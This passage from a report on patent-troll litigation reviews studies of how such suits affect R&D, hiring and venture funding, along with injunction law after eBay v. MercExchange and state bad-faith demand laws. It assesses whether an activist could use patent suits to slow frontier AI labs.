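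The way they sorted the companies raises a similar worry. A company counts as having settled or lost only if all the NPE suits against it in that year ended that way. Dismissals and defense wins make up 12% of the outcomes but 22% of the observations, which suggests that a company with nine settlements and one dismissal landed in the comparison group. If each suit has a 12% chance of ending in a dismissal or defense win, a company that faces ten suits in a year has a 72% chance of at least one. Companies sued that often tend to be technology giants, whose research budgets were growing quickly in this period with or without NPEs. This is a bigger concern for the $164 million figure than for the share-of-assets test, which adjusts for company size and cash.

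Most of the licenses that the FTC traced to assertion entities that mainly sued brought in less than $300,000, and defending a large NPE case costs $4 million. The gap in research spending, $164 million a year, is more than 500 times the first figure and 41 times the second. Public companies probably pay more than $300,000 for a license, and some face many suits, but lost cash alone still can't plausibly explain the gap. Either settling changes what managers are willing to invest in, for instance by making them avoid a whole product area, or much of the gap exists because companies that settle differ from those that don't. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

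Even a perfect version of this test would miss part of the effect an activist cares about. Both groups lost staff time to the suits. If that slows research at every defendant, including those that win, comparing the groups would not show the slowdown they share.

### The attack on the first draft

An early version of the study circulated in 2014, while Congress was considering bills to restrain NPEs, and estimated the fall in R&D at about $200 million a year. The Center for the Protection of Intellectual Property (CPIP), then at George Mason University, responded that the study "should receive no credit" in the debate. CPIP's *Cohen et al. “Patent Trolls” Study Uses Incomplete Data* (2014) draws on a response paper by Ted Sichelman, a law professor at the University of San Diego.

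Several of the objections no longer apply to the final version. Sichelman complained that the draft's research-spending result relied on only 35 "wins", but the final version has 533 observations in the comparison group. It also separates lone inventors from companies that buy patents in bulk, which the draft had grouped together, and drops universities and manufacturers that sue outside their own industry. Because the draft's sample of defendants was incomplete, the researchers switched to broader data and repeated their analysis on a public dataset that other academics had coded by hand for 2010 and 2012.

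Sichelman also suspected that NPEs sue software and internet companies for ordinary reasons, and that these companies happen to hold a lot of cash. The final version compares each company with itself in other years, which removes fixed differences between industries. Excluding information technology companies hardly changes the link between cash and lawsuits.

CPIP has a stronger argument about how to interpret the targeting. Anyone who sues for money reasonably prefers a defendant that can pay. A lumber company can also infringe a software patent by running the software, so its "unrelated" profits may be related after all. Cohen and colleagues reply that small inventors also want money but don't show the same preference for defendants with cash. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't prove that the assertion entities' cases were bad. The motive matters little for slowing AI. The objections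 that matter are about why companies settle, and better data on NPEs can't resolve them.

### Other ways of measuring the damage

In *Does Patent Litigation Reduce Corporate R&D?* (2014), Roger Smeets, then at Rutgers University, studied how being sued for patent infringement affects a company's R&D, whether the company wins or loses. The study matched public companies accused of infringement with similar companies that were not, based on their estimated likelihood of being sued. Smeets compared how R&D changed within each pair and found that it fell at the accused companies.

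James Bessen, an economist at Boston University and a prominent critic of NPEs, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2014 that small companies in extensive litigation had been putting about 20% of their operating expenses into R&D and cut that share by 3 to 5 percentage points, or about 19% in relative terms. This is close to Cohen and colleagues' figure and comes from a design with different weaknesses. Matching can't account for factors missing from the data, such as a product launch that attracts both lawsuits and a temporary burst of research. The result also concerns small companies in heavy litigation, which are very different from Google.

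Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied lawsuits that one NPE, Acacia, brought against several makers of software for storing and sending medical images. The same companies also sold software for text-based medical records, which Acacia's patents did not cover, so Tucker used it as a comparison. Sales of the imaging software fell by about a third relative to the text software during the suits. Tucker attributed the drop to the companies' decision to stop making small improvements to the imaging products. Stopping makes sense if a company fears higher damages for continuing to develop a product after a patent owner has accused it of infringement.

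This may be the most interesting result for slowing AI, because it suggests how a suit could harm a company far more than the cost of settling. But Tucker measured sales and product updates, not total research, and engineers who stop improving one product can move to another. In a 2016 draft, Cohen and colleagues cite both Smeets and Tucker as evidence that NPE suits reduce innovation at the companies they target.

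Bessen and Michael Meurer, a law professor at Boston University, used a survey of 82 companies and RPX's litigation records to estimate what NPE claims cost defendants across the whole economy. They arrived at $29 billion in 2011 for legal fees, settlements and licenses. Most of the companies that NPEs sued were small, and the median company they sued had revenue of $10.8 million a year. Studies of public companies leave out nearly all of these small companies.

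Members of Congress often cited the $29 billion, and defenders of patents often attacked it. In March 2015, 40 economists and law professors wrote to the House and Senate judiciary committees that the data behind a proposed reform were "flawed, unreliable and incomplete". IPWatchdog's *Professors Urge Caution on Patent Reform* (2015), from a website that favors strong patents, dismisses the $29 billion as fiction. Two complaints about the figure are serious. The first is that RPX sells protection against NPEs, so the companies it could survey may have had more trouble with them than most. The second is that most of the $29 billion consists of payments to patent owners, which transfer money rather than destroy it. This second complaint matters for economic policy but hardly at all for an activist, because a lab that pays a settlement has less money for research no matter who receives the payment.

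An earlier study by Bessen, Meurer and Jennifer Ford found an even larger figure. They measured how much defendants' share prices fell around the day of a lawsuit, after adjusting for overall market movements, and multiplied the drop by each company's value. The losses came to more than $80 billion a year from 2007 to 2010, equal to over a quarter of American industrial R&D.

In the Cato Institute's *83 Billion Patent Litigation Fallacy*, Ron Katznelson rejects both the estimate and the idea that it shows a large disincentive to innovate. Caution is warranted because small errors can greatly change the total. A 0.3% drop in the share price of a $100 billion company counts as a $300 million loss, and shares in such companies routinely move more than that in a day for no clear reason. The comparison with R&D only gives a sense of scale, because shareholders lost the money on paper and the companies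 did not necessarily take any of it out of their research budgets.

### Do NPEs pay for new inventions?

If NPEs pass money on to inventors, their suits could reduce research at the defendants and increase it elsewhere. A lone inventor usually can't afford the millions of dollars it takes to enforce a good patent against a large company. An NPE can buy the patent, or sue in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and the prospect of a sale gives other inventors a reason to start work. Schwartz (2014), in *On Mass Patent Aggregators*, calls the view that NPEs merely siphon money from innovative manufacturers "exaggerated and overly simplistic".

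The share that reaches inventors is disputed. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate by Bessen, Ford and Meurer that inventors get five cents for every dollar that companies pay NPEs in damages. CPIP objects that the work covers only 12 publicly traded patent buyers, and maintains that many others give inventors half of what remains after legal costs. Under that split, if an NPE wins $10 million and spends $6 million on the case, the inventor still gets only $2 million, or 20 cents on the dollar. Inventors who sue on their own keep all of what remains after legal fees.

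Cohen and colleagues also checked whether individual inventors received a growing share of patents in the fields where NPEs sue most. They found no increase between 1995 and 2010, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out, and the share could have stayed flat even if individual inventors patented more, as long as everyone else did too. There is better evidence that patents matter to small companies in general. Galasso and Schankerman found that owners who lost a patent in court filed about 50% fewer new ones over the next five years, and the effect was large for small and medium-sized firms. This doesn't establish whether those firms need NPEs to enforce their patents.

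NPEs may also be too small to matter much in either direction. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) describes a study of 26 publicly traded patent assertion entities from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Most had less revenue than a typical Safeway supermarket, and the study concluded that as a group they could neither help nor hurt the American high-tech sector much. That conclusion fits the small settlements in the FTC's data but is hard to reconcile with losses of $80 billion a year. However, most NPEs are private companies, which the Hoover study did not cover.

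### Newer research

Recent studies support the view that NPE suits change what companies do, but they neither confirm nor refute the 20% figure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Escaping the patent trolls* that after a first NPE suit, companies build more on technology they developed themselves, which gives the next plaintiff less to sue over. A company can do this without cutting research spending, though it may end up with worse technology if the best ideas came from outside. Frontier labs already develop many of their methods in-house, so they may have less to change.

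In *The Efficiency of Patent Litigation*, Antill, Celik and colleagues (2026) examine whether the gains to patent owners make up for the harm to defendants. They built a mathematical model of an economy in which companies invent, sue and get sued, and chose its parameters to match data on American firms. In the model, strong patent rights have two opposite effects on research. They make it less attractive because an older patent may block a company's invention. They also make it more attractive because a company that gets past that obstacle can use its own patent to hold off competitors for longer.

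With realistic parameters, the discouraging effect is larger. Doubling the cost of filing a suit increases innovation, speeds up growth, and raises the model's measure of social welfare by 1.85%. In simulations with more patent troll activity, innovation falls as money moves from research to litigation, and the fall is especially clear among companies trying to enter an industry. Companies that are short of money also benefit more than others from rules that favor defendants. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they are consistent with Smeets's result for small companies. They suggest that it would be hard to slow the leaders with lawsuits without also driving out their challengers.

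Antill and colleagues also find that making suits harder does more for innovation when the plaintiff wants to protect its market share than when it wants a payment. That is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' finding that only NPE suits reduce research, but Cohen and colleagues had few practicing-entity cases, so the newer result may well be the better guide. Like a company protecting its market, an activist would want the defendant to stop and would need a court willing to order that.

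## BlackBerry, eBay and the threat of a court-ordered shutdown

Until 2006, when a patent owner won in court, American judges almost always issued an injunction ordering the losing company to stop infringing, even if the owner made no products. The Supreme Court ended that practice in May 2006 with *eBay v. MercExchange*. The change came suddenly, so economists could compare companies' research before and after it to see how the threat of an injunction had affected that research. The BlackBerry case, which made the threat famous, had ended about ten weeks before the ruling.

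### NTP v. Research In Motion

The Canadian company Research In Motion (RIM) made the BlackBerry, the phone many executives and officials used to read their email. NTP, a small licensing company, sued RIM in 2001 over patents on wireless email. As Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2018) recount in *Patent Policy and American Innovation After eBay*, the trial court found that the patents were valid and that RIM had infringed them. It awarded $54 million for past use and issued a permanent injunction, which it suspended during the appeal. The patents covered a small fraction of the technology in the BlackBerry system, but the system's parts depended on each other, so an injunction threatened the whole service.

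RIM won one point on appeal that would help an AI lab. The relay that routed its customers' emails was in Canada, and in 2005 the Federal Circuit held that nobody uses a patented method "within" the United States unless every step happens there. A lab could therefore avoid infringing a US patent on a training method by running one of the patented steps in a foreign data center. RIM still infringed because NTP also had claims on the whole system, which RIM's customers were using in the United States.

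In March 2006, RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle (Barnett 2020, *The Long Shadow of the Blackberry Shutdown That Wasn't*). That was eleven times the damages award and almost half of RIM's revenue in the previous year. The patent office's appeals board later found several of NTP's claims invalid, but the review took years and RIM could not wait for it.

Part of the $612.5 million paid for the right to keep using the patents, which the $54 million did not cover, so the gap between the two figures overstates the hold-up. Still, *Roadblock to Innovation* (Mezzanotti, 2017) quotes a patent litigator who thought the settlement would have been a tenth as large if RIM had known it could defeat the injunction. Barnett, a law professor who favors strong patent rights, disputes the usual account of NTP as a classic troll. One of its founders was an inventor with about 50 US patents, and NTP had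 tried to license them to device makers and phone companies.

The payment did not visibly slow RIM's research. RIM had just paid almost half a year's revenue, yet its R&D spending more than doubled, from about $160 million in the fiscal year that ended in March 2006 to about $360 million two years later. RIM was growing very fast and might have spent even more without the settlement, but the result is not encouraging for anyone who hopes to slow a booming company this way.

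### What an injunction adds to the price

The earlier settlement formula can take account of injunctions. As before, *p* is the defendant's chance of losing, *D* the damages, *C* the defendant's legal costs and *c* the plaintiff's. Let *q* be the chance that a plaintiff who wins also gets an injunction, and *S* the price the defendant would then pay to have it lifted:

Most the defendant pays = *p*(*D* + *qS*) + *C*

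Least the plaintiff accepts = *p*(*D* + *qS*) − *c*

Suppose a company could have avoided a patent for $5 million while designing its product. It didn't know about the patent, and now that millions of people use the product, a shutdown would cost it $1 billion. The invention is worth at most $5 million to the company, but an NPE with an injunction could demand anything up to $1 billion. If they split the difference, *S* is $500 million. The table keeps the damages at $50 million and the legal costs at $4 million and $2 million. Its first two rows use the injunction rates measured for all winning plaintiffs before the eBay ruling and for patent assertion entities after it.

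| Chance of an injunction after a win | Settlement range if the defendant has a 20% chance of losing | Settlement range if it has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $103 million to $109 million | $8.5 million to $14.5 million |
| 16% | $24 million to $30 million | $0.6 million to $6.6 million |
| None | $8 million to $14 million | less than zero to $5 million |

When courts granted injunctions almost automatically, even the owner of the very weak patent would expect to make money by going to trial, so its threat to sue was believable. If courts granted injunctions 16% of the time, the owner would barely break even.

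The formula assumes that the plaintiff will sell. If an activist refused, the defendant would face the full $1 billion loss. At the 16% rate and a 20% chance of losing the case, the expected loss would be $32 million. It would be worth spending up to that much on lawyers to defeat the patent or on engineers to remove the method before trial.

### The eBay ruling

MercExchange, a small patent owner, sued eBay in 2001 for infringing patents, including one on eBay's "Buy It Now" button. It won $30 million, but the trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision under its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction unless there is a good reason to refuse.

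The Supreme Court rejected both approaches as too categorical. It held that a patent owner must meet the same test as anyone else who asks for a permanent injunction, by showing that:

1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. money damages cannot adequately compensate it;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

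The Court did not bar NPEs from getting injunctions. But in a separate opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that some firms used patents mainly to obtain license fees, and that an injunction gave them a way to charge "exorbitant" ones. Barnett argues that the lower courts have in practice followed Kennedy. They can reason that a company that sells licenses has already put a price on its invention, which suggests that money is enough compensation. MercExchange never got its injunction and sold the patents to eBay in 2008.

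The best figures come from law professor Christopher Seaman's study of 218 decisions, which Mezzanotti and Simcoe summarize. After the eBay ruling, courts granted 86% of requests for permanent injunctions when the two sides competed and 21% when they did not. They granted 4 of 25 requests from patent assertion entities. Requests succeeded 53% of the time for software patents, compared with 93% for drug and biotechnology patents.

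Twenty-five requests is a small sample, and the 16% probably overstates assertion entities' chances, because owners with little hope of winning an injunction tend not to request one. Another study that Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite found that plaintiffs asked for any kind of injunction in 7.7% of patent cases before the ruling and 4.3% after it. Some of that drop may be an artifact of the 2011 law that split suits against several defendants into separate cases.

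Judges who refuse an injunction often set the royalty for future use above the ordinary rate, because the company now knows it is infringing. Barnett still thinks the scarcity of injunctions has encouraged large companies to infringe first and pay later, and cites a former head of patents at Apple who said such "efficient infringement" could almost be seen as a "fiduciary responsibility" for cash-rich firms. A frontier lab with good lawyers could make the same calculation and keep using a valuable method while the case dragged on.

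### The government takes the patent owners' side

The Justice Department and the patent office have recently tried to make injunctions easier for NPEs to get. Fenwick's *Reassessing Irreparable Harm* (2025) reports that the two agencies filed a statement in *Radian v. Samsung* in June 2025, arguing that the eBay decision did not bar NPEs from proving irreparable harm. Radian had asked for a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before trial. Preliminary injunctions would matter most to an activist in a fast-moving field, but NPEs have rarely obtained them.

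The DOJ and USPTO filed another statement in February 2026, in *Collision Communications v. Samsung*. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ and USPTO File Statement Backing Injunctions for NPEs* (2026), the government argued that infringement damages can be hard to calculate, and that this difficulty can support a finding of irreparable harm. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) quotes the government's description of a patent as a "unique asset" that deserves protection even when an NPE owns it.

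In October 2025, a jury awarded Collision Communications more than $445 million against Samsung over four patents on phone technology. Collision sought an injunction on only one of them because the other three were close to expiring. Judge Rodney Gilstrap, who hears patent cases in Marshall, Texas, denied it in May 2026 (*Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd.*, published by FindLaw).

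Collision passed the first two parts of the test. It had tried to get its design into Samsung's phones and lost out to Samsung's own engineers. Gilstrap held that this loss and the continuing infringement together amounted to irreparable harm. He also rejected the idea that owners who don't use their patents have weaker rights, observing that the patent office does not put a gold seal on some patents and a silver one on others.

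Collision failed the last two parts because it offered hardly any evidence on them. It identified no hardship it would suffer without an injunction. It asserted that Samsung could easily comply, but at trial it had argued, to support a large award, that its technology had no adequate alternative. Samsung argued that blocking its phones would hurt the public, which buys 30% of its smartphones from the company. Gilstrap was unimpressed by the suggestion that Samsung was too big for an injunction, but Collision had the burden of proof.

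Patent commentators disagree about how much the ruling helps NPEs. Crouch (2026), in *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*, considers the rejection of a special rule against NPEs the key passage, and thinks Gilstrap adopted the government's suggestions. The patent news site ip fray (2026) saw no sign that the government's statement had influenced the decision. A second ip fray article, *NPEs seeking U.S. patent injunctions won't benefit*, called the finding of irreparable harm "clearly erroneous" because Collision had lost the contest for Samsung's business 12 years earlier, when it had a different business model. Few NPEs have a comparable history. The government also offered little help with the two parts on which the request failed. According to Rich (2026), its statement addressed them only in a footnote.

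A bill in Congress, the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, would do more. Reintroduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Chris Coons in February 2025, it would bring back the presumption that a winning patent owner gets an injunction (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Coons Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Restore Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Defendants could rebut the presumption, but they would have to produce the evidence. In a case like Collision's, where neither side offered much evidence, the patent owner would probably get an injunction. LegiScan's *US SB708* (2025) still listed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

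### An owner who refuses every license

An activist who owned a patent without using it would resemble Eastern Paper Bag, which had patented a bag-making machine but never used it. In *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court still let Eastern block a competitor, because an owner may use property or not "without question of motive". The ruling is still good law, and the Court cited it in eBay when it rejected the trial judge's treatment of owners who don't use their patents. Unlike an activist, though, Eastern sold paper bags, so the injunction protected its business.

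An activist would have a stronger case than an ordinary NPE that money is inadequate compensation. Samsung argued that Collision had expected to license its patent for a royalty and could therefore accept one from Samsung. That argument doesn't work against an owner who has never offered a license.

The activist would have more trouble naming an injury, because it has no customers to lose and the harm it fears from AI would fall on everyone. It could argue, as Collision did, that the lab has taken away its power to refuse permission, but courts have held since eBay that infringement alone does not prove irreparable harm. Gilstrap counted the continuing infringement as harm only alongside the lost business.

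The balance of hardships would probably also favor the lab, although courts give less weight to losses a company brought on itself by building a business on someone else's patent. The activist could answer that the lab can switch to another method. An easy switch would make the injunction easier to get, but the injunction would then hardly slow the lab. If switching would take a year, the injunction would be more useful to the activist, but the lab would have a much stronger case that it is too harsh.

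Microsoft's experience shows how little an injunction may do. i4i, a small company that sold software for Microsoft Word, won a patent suit over Word's custom XML feature, a tool for labeling parts of a document. The Federal Circuit upheld an injunction in 2009, and Microsoft removed the feature from new copies of Word within months and kept selling the program.

The judge would have to weigh the public-interest factor, so the activist's lawyers could argue that advanced AI is dangerous and that the public would be safer without the method. The lab would reply that millions of people rely on its products. The activist would have the burden of proof, and even a judge who shared its fears might ask how blocking one training method would reduce the danger if the lab could train an equally capable model with another.

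Past cases are not encouraging for plaintiffs who want a shutdown. In 1934 a federal appeals court refused to shut down a Milwaukee sewage plant that infringed a patent, because the city would have had to dump raw sewage into Lake Michigan. In 1945 another appeals court considered patents on adding vitamin D to food. Their owner, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin, would not license them to makers of margarine, which competed with Wisconsin's butter. The judges were plainly troubled that the owner was keeping the vitamin from poor people who ate margarine, though they struck down the patents on other grounds. A judge might be similarly reluctant to keep a lab's medical or educational products from the public.

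The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports, does not apply the eBay test. But a patent owner there must show that a US industry exists around the patent, which would be hard for an activist that neither makes nor licenses anything. The agency is more useful against imported hardware, such as the AI chips that some patent owners have tried to block, than against a model that a lab trains in California.

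### When the defendant works for the government

A lab could escape an injunction for work it does for the federal government. Under Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, a patent owner cannot sue a contractor for using an invention for the government with the government's "authorization or consent". The owner must instead sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, where it can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction.

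Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918, after Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned that manufacturers were reluctant to take war contracts because patent owners might sue them. The issue came up again in the BlackBerry case, when the Justice Department asked the court to make sure an injunction would not cut off federal employees.

The government can consent to a contractor's use of patented inventions without naming each patent. A standard clause in federal research contracts gives this consent for every invention the contractor uses in doing the work, while the usual clause in supply contracts is narrower. If an agency paid a lab to develop a model under the research clause, the owner of a patent on the training method could claim money from the government but could not stop the training.

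The protection does not cover a lab's ordinary business, so the patent owner could still sue if the lab used the patented method to run a chatbot for the public. The outcome is less clear if a lab trained a single model and sold it to both the Pentagon and the public, because the training might count only partly as government work, or not at all. But an administration that considered the lab important to national security could try to settle the matter by contracting for the training itself. It would have a good reason to do so if a campaign came close to stopping a leading lab.

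### What happened to research after eBay

Mezzanotti used the eBay ruling to measure how the threat of an injunction affected research. The ruling applied to every company, so there was no untouched group for comparison. But it should have mattered more to companies in fields where patent owners sue a lot. Mezzanotti sorted inventions into more than 400 technology classes, measured how much litigation each class had, and weighted each class by its share of the company's patents:

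Exposure = sum over all classes of (share of the company's patents in the class × litigation intensity of the class)

Suppose 70% of a company's patents are in a software class with 4 lawsuits per 1,000 patents, and 30% are in a chemical class with 1 per 1,000. Its exposure is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.1. The study then used difference-in-differences to test whether companies with high exposure before the ruling changed more after it than companies with low exposure.

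After the eBay ruling, in a sample of almost 20,000 innovative companies, a company one standard deviation more exposed to patent litigation than another increased its patent applications by 3% more, or almost one extra patent over two years. Among public companies, research spending as a share of assets rose by 8% more. If both companies had been spending 10% of their assets on research and the less exposed one stayed there, the other would have gone to 10.8%. These figures come from the 2017 draft of *Roadblock to Innovation*. The version published in *Management Science* in 2021 reached the same main conclusion, that the ruling led to a general increase in innovation.

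Companies could have filed more patents without inventing more, so Mezzanotti checked how often later patents cited the new ones and found that average quality had not fallen. The more exposed companies also became more likely to produce one of the most cited patents in a field, and the share of their patents that looked defensive grew less than it did at other companies.

This matters for the fear that lawsuits would make labs patent more. Exposed companies patented more after eBay weakened the threat of an injunction, whereas earlier research on chip makers in the 1990s had linked a stronger threat to more patenting. Companies may have stopped worrying that patents in a litigious field would attract plaintiffs. A stronger threat today might not reverse the change, but the eBay evidence does not support the idea that patent threats always push companies toward disclosure.

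Investors seem to have expected the ruling to hurt NPEs. Shares in ten publicly traded NPEs fell by 3.3% to 3.8% on the day, and by about 10% in total around the decision. The sample is small and includes firms such as Rambus that do a good deal of their own research.

The main weakness of Mezzanotti's study is that it measures only differences between companies. A gap of 8% could mean that exposed companies raised their research spending, that the others cut theirs, or both. Fields with a lot of patent litigation, such as software and phones, were also changing rapidly for other reasons. In addition, the Supreme Court made it easier to invalidate patents for obviousness in 2007, which probably helped the exposed companies. Mezzanotti controlled for trends in broad technology areas, but that may not have removed all of these effects.

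Antill and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 2003 to 2020 and also found that research spending rose more at companies in litigious fields. Their result has most of the same weaknesses because they used the same design. In their economic model, a reform like eBay raises social welfare by 2.98%, a larger gain than from doubling the cost of filing a suit. Christian Helmers and Brian Love's findings on eBay also agree with Mezzanotti's, according to the blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2023).

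Across the economy as a whole, however, Mezzanotti and the Boston University economist Simcoe found no sign that innovation had fallen after the eBay ruling. They looked at patenting, research spending, venture capital and productivity. They also compared computing and communications with life sciences and other manufacturing, assuming that the ruling mattered most in computing. They found no effect on aggregate innovation in either direction.

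Intel funded the study with a grant, and a lobby group that represented Intel had argued against automatic injunctions in the eBay case. The researchers kept control of the work, published their data and code, and say they did not measure the ruling's causal effect. They set out to test the claim that weaker patent rights had badly damaged American innovation, and their evidence counts against it.

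It also counts against the idea that injunctions could slow a whole industry. If the threat of injunctions had been holding computing companies back a great deal, research in computing should have pulled ahead once the Court weakened that threat. The two studies can both be right if gains at some companies were offset by losses at others that had relied on injunctions to protect their own inventions. Mezzanotti's results fit that explanation, since research spending rose more at companies that were unlikely to sue.

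### Companies that can raise money easily

Mezzanotti found evidence that the threat of litigation reduces research in two ways. It lowers the profit a company can expect from an invention, and it uses up money the company could have spent on research. The second effect matters only if the company can't easily replace the money. Companies that probably had trouble raising capital before the eBay ruling increased their research spending more after it than other companies did, which suggests that lack of money was an important part of the problem.

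Cohen and colleagues found that companies spent 20% less on research after NPE suits, and the same explanation may apply to some of them. A start-up that pays a settlement and can't find new investors has to cut spending, and research is likely to be a large part of its budget. A frontier lab could raise the money instead.

The threat of an injunction can still reduce profits for companies that raise money easily. Mezzanotti found that companies moved toward projects in more litigious fields after the eBay ruling, so the threat of injunctions had probably discouraged some research. A credible threat of an injunction might likewise persuade an AI lab to drop a particular method, but the lab would have much less reason to cut its overall AI spending because it could put the money into another method.

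Labs that spend more than they earn also depend on investors, and a possible shutdown might scare them off. But investors in a large lab would have little to fear from a typical NPE suit. Suppose the lab is worth $500 billion, has a 20% chance of losing, and would lose $10 billion in value if the court granted an injunction. At the 16% rate, the expected loss is $320 million, or less than 0.1% of the lab's value. For a $200 million start-up that has the same odds and would lose half its value, the expected loss is $3.2 million. Adding $4 million in legal costs brings the total to 3.6% of the start-up's value, more than fifty times the lab's proportion.

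## State laws against bad-faith patent demands and their effect on hiring

Many small companies that deal with a non-practicing entity (NPE) get a letter that accuses them of infringing a patent and offers a license for a fee, but never go to court. *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* (Dayani, 2023) reports that a company called MPHJ sent such letters to more than 16,000 small firms between 2012 and 2013 and filed no lawsuits in that time. Starting with Vermont in 2013, state legislatures passed laws that made it risky to send these letters in bad faith. Because the states acted at different times, economists could compare hiring in states that had a law with hiring in states that didn't yet.

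### What the laws penalize

Vermont passed its law on May 22, 2013, as Mondaq's *A New Weapon In The War Against Frivolous Patent Litigation?* reports. Local companies had complained about demand letters, and lawyers at the firm DRM helped develop the legal approach. DRM's *Vermont House and Senate Approve Legislation Prohibiting Bad Faith Patent Infringement Claims* describes the companies' "deep sense of powerlessness."

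The Vermont General Assembly's statute *Bad Faith Assertions of Patent Infringement* lists signs of bad faith for judges to consider. One is a demand letter that omits the patent number, the owner's name or facts about how the company allegedly infringes. Others are failing to compare the patent's claims with the company's product before sending the letter, and demanding payment unreasonably fast. A judge may count in the sender's favor that the sender is the inventor, a university or a company that has invested substantially in using the patent.

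A company that receives a bad-faith demand can sue the sender for its damages and legal fees. The judge can also award $50,000 or three times the total of damages, costs and fees, whichever is greater. If the company's only loss was $20,000 in legal fees, it could recover $80,000. A sender that hopes to collect $1,000 per letter would need 80 payments to cover that award. If bad faith looks reasonably likely, the judge can also make the sender post a bond of up to $250,000.

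Other states copied much, but not all, of this. Virginia, for example, lets only its attorney general sue, according to the law firm Finnegan. Some of the statutes have survived legal challenges (Roberts, 2025, *Closing in on the Patent Troll*), but federal patent law restricts what any state can do. A paper summarized in Engine's *Taking on Patent Trolls in the States* concludes that states can only really fight trolls that "explicitly lie in their letters".

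### Why the timing allows a causal test

By early 2018, 35 states had passed a law of this kind. If they had all done so on the same day, nobody could have separated the laws' effect from everything else that was happening in the economy. Dayani instead uses a difference-in-differences model:

Outcome = state average + average for that quarter + *β* × (1 if the state has a law, 0 if not) + controls

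The first term removes permanent differences between states, and the second removes national booms and slumps. The effect of the law is *β*, and each new law provides another test of it. A recession or boom could be mistaken for that effect only if one kept happening in state after state just as the law passed.

Dayani thinks it is unlikely that states passed these laws because their technology companies were already thriving and influential. Small businesses pushed for the laws in some states, and financial institutions did in others. California, which has the most powerful technology companies, had no such law when Dayani wrote. A 2015 bill there failed over disagreements about amendments.

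The model has a known flaw in that it compares states that adopted laws late with states that adopted them early. If the early laws' effects are still growing, the later laws look weaker than they are. Dayani got similar results with two methods that correct for this, helped by the 15 states that never passed a law.

### Hiring and finance at start-ups

*Patent trolls and startup employment* (Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi, 2019) studied the laws in 32 states and found that they increased employment at high-tech start-ups by 4.4%, mostly at information technology firms, which NPEs often sue. At a start-up with 50 employees, that is about two more jobs.

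The 4.4% average increase in employment seems large for such narrow laws. Chien (2012), in *Startups and Patent Trolls*, surveyed 223 technology start-ups, of which 79, or 35%, had received a patent demand. If the laws had stopped every demand and helped only the companies that would have received one, employment at those companies would have had to rise by about 12% to produce that average. The implied effect is probably larger, because the laws can't have stopped every demand. The 35% figure may also be too high, since the sample wasn't random and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and a lower share would raise the implied effect further.

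The effect on hiring is more plausible if start-ups that never received a demand letter also benefited, and the evidence on finance suggests they did. Appel and colleagues found that better access to venture capital and to loans backed by patents was a key reason for the extra hiring. An investor who worries less about patent demands may fund more companies, including ones that no NPE would have noticed. The result on loans is a bit surprising, because NPEs are among the likely buyers when a lender has to sell a failed start-up's patents. Lenders apparently cared more about the borrower's survival than about the resale value of its patents.

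The size of these effects depends on the version of the study. A December 2016 draft by Appel and colleagues found an increase of only 1.8%, but for small high-tech firms in general rather than start-ups. It also found fewer bankruptcies, and 19% more companies receiving venture capital in states where venture capitalists were already established. Bloomberg View's *How to Slay the Patent Trolls* (2017) puts the increase in venture funding at 14%. The consistent direction of these results is more reassuring than any single figure.

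The 2016 draft also found no significant change in employment at larger firms, but the laws were a poor test of whether patent threats affect hiring there. Dayani found that NPE suits fell after states passed the laws, and that the whole decline was in suits against small and private defendants. Larger public companies kept getting sued, so they had little reason to change their hiring. None of these studies measures how NPE suits affect hiring at a company the size of Google.

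### Venture investment

Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015), in *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity*, looked at venture capital without using the state laws. They counted the patents in lawsuits in each industry, federal court district and year from 1995 to 2012, and compared the counts with venture investment in the same places:

Venture investment = *aL* − *bL*² + controls

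Here *L* is the number of litigated patents. When *a* and *b* are both positive, investment rises with litigation at first, peaks at *L* = *a*/(2*b*), and then falls. A healthy industry naturally has some litigation, since people sue over valuable inventions and investors like to know that courts will protect them. For software patents, the study's estimates of *a* = 9.207 and *b* = 0.0397 put the peak at about 116 litigated patents per industry, district and year, compared with about 188 for other patents.

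The average was only 2.4, so very few places were near the peak. Kiebzak and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly small number of observations seem to determine the curve's shape.

Their results for plaintiffs that had filed at least 20 patent suits, a rough stand-in for NPEs, are more relevant. Suits by these plaintiffs were associated with lower investment from the start. Each additional patent they litigated was associated with about $1.9 million less venture capital in the paper's main table, or $2.7 million less in its text. The researchers estimate that without these suits, venture investment over five years would have been $21.8 billion higher (95% confidence interval: $8.1 billion to $41.8 billion) than the $131 billion investors actually put in.

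This is weaker evidence than the state laws provide. A plaintiff can sue a California start-up in another state, so the lawsuits and the investment in a district may involve different companies. The result also loses statistical significance if the threshold for a frequent plaintiff is 25 suits instead of 20. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, funded the study. Still, its result agrees with what Appel and colleagues found using a better method. Investors also describe the same behavior. Kiebzak and colleagues cite a survey of 200 venture capitalists in which every respondent said that an existing patent demand could be a major deterrent to investing.

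### Do inventors leave sued companies?

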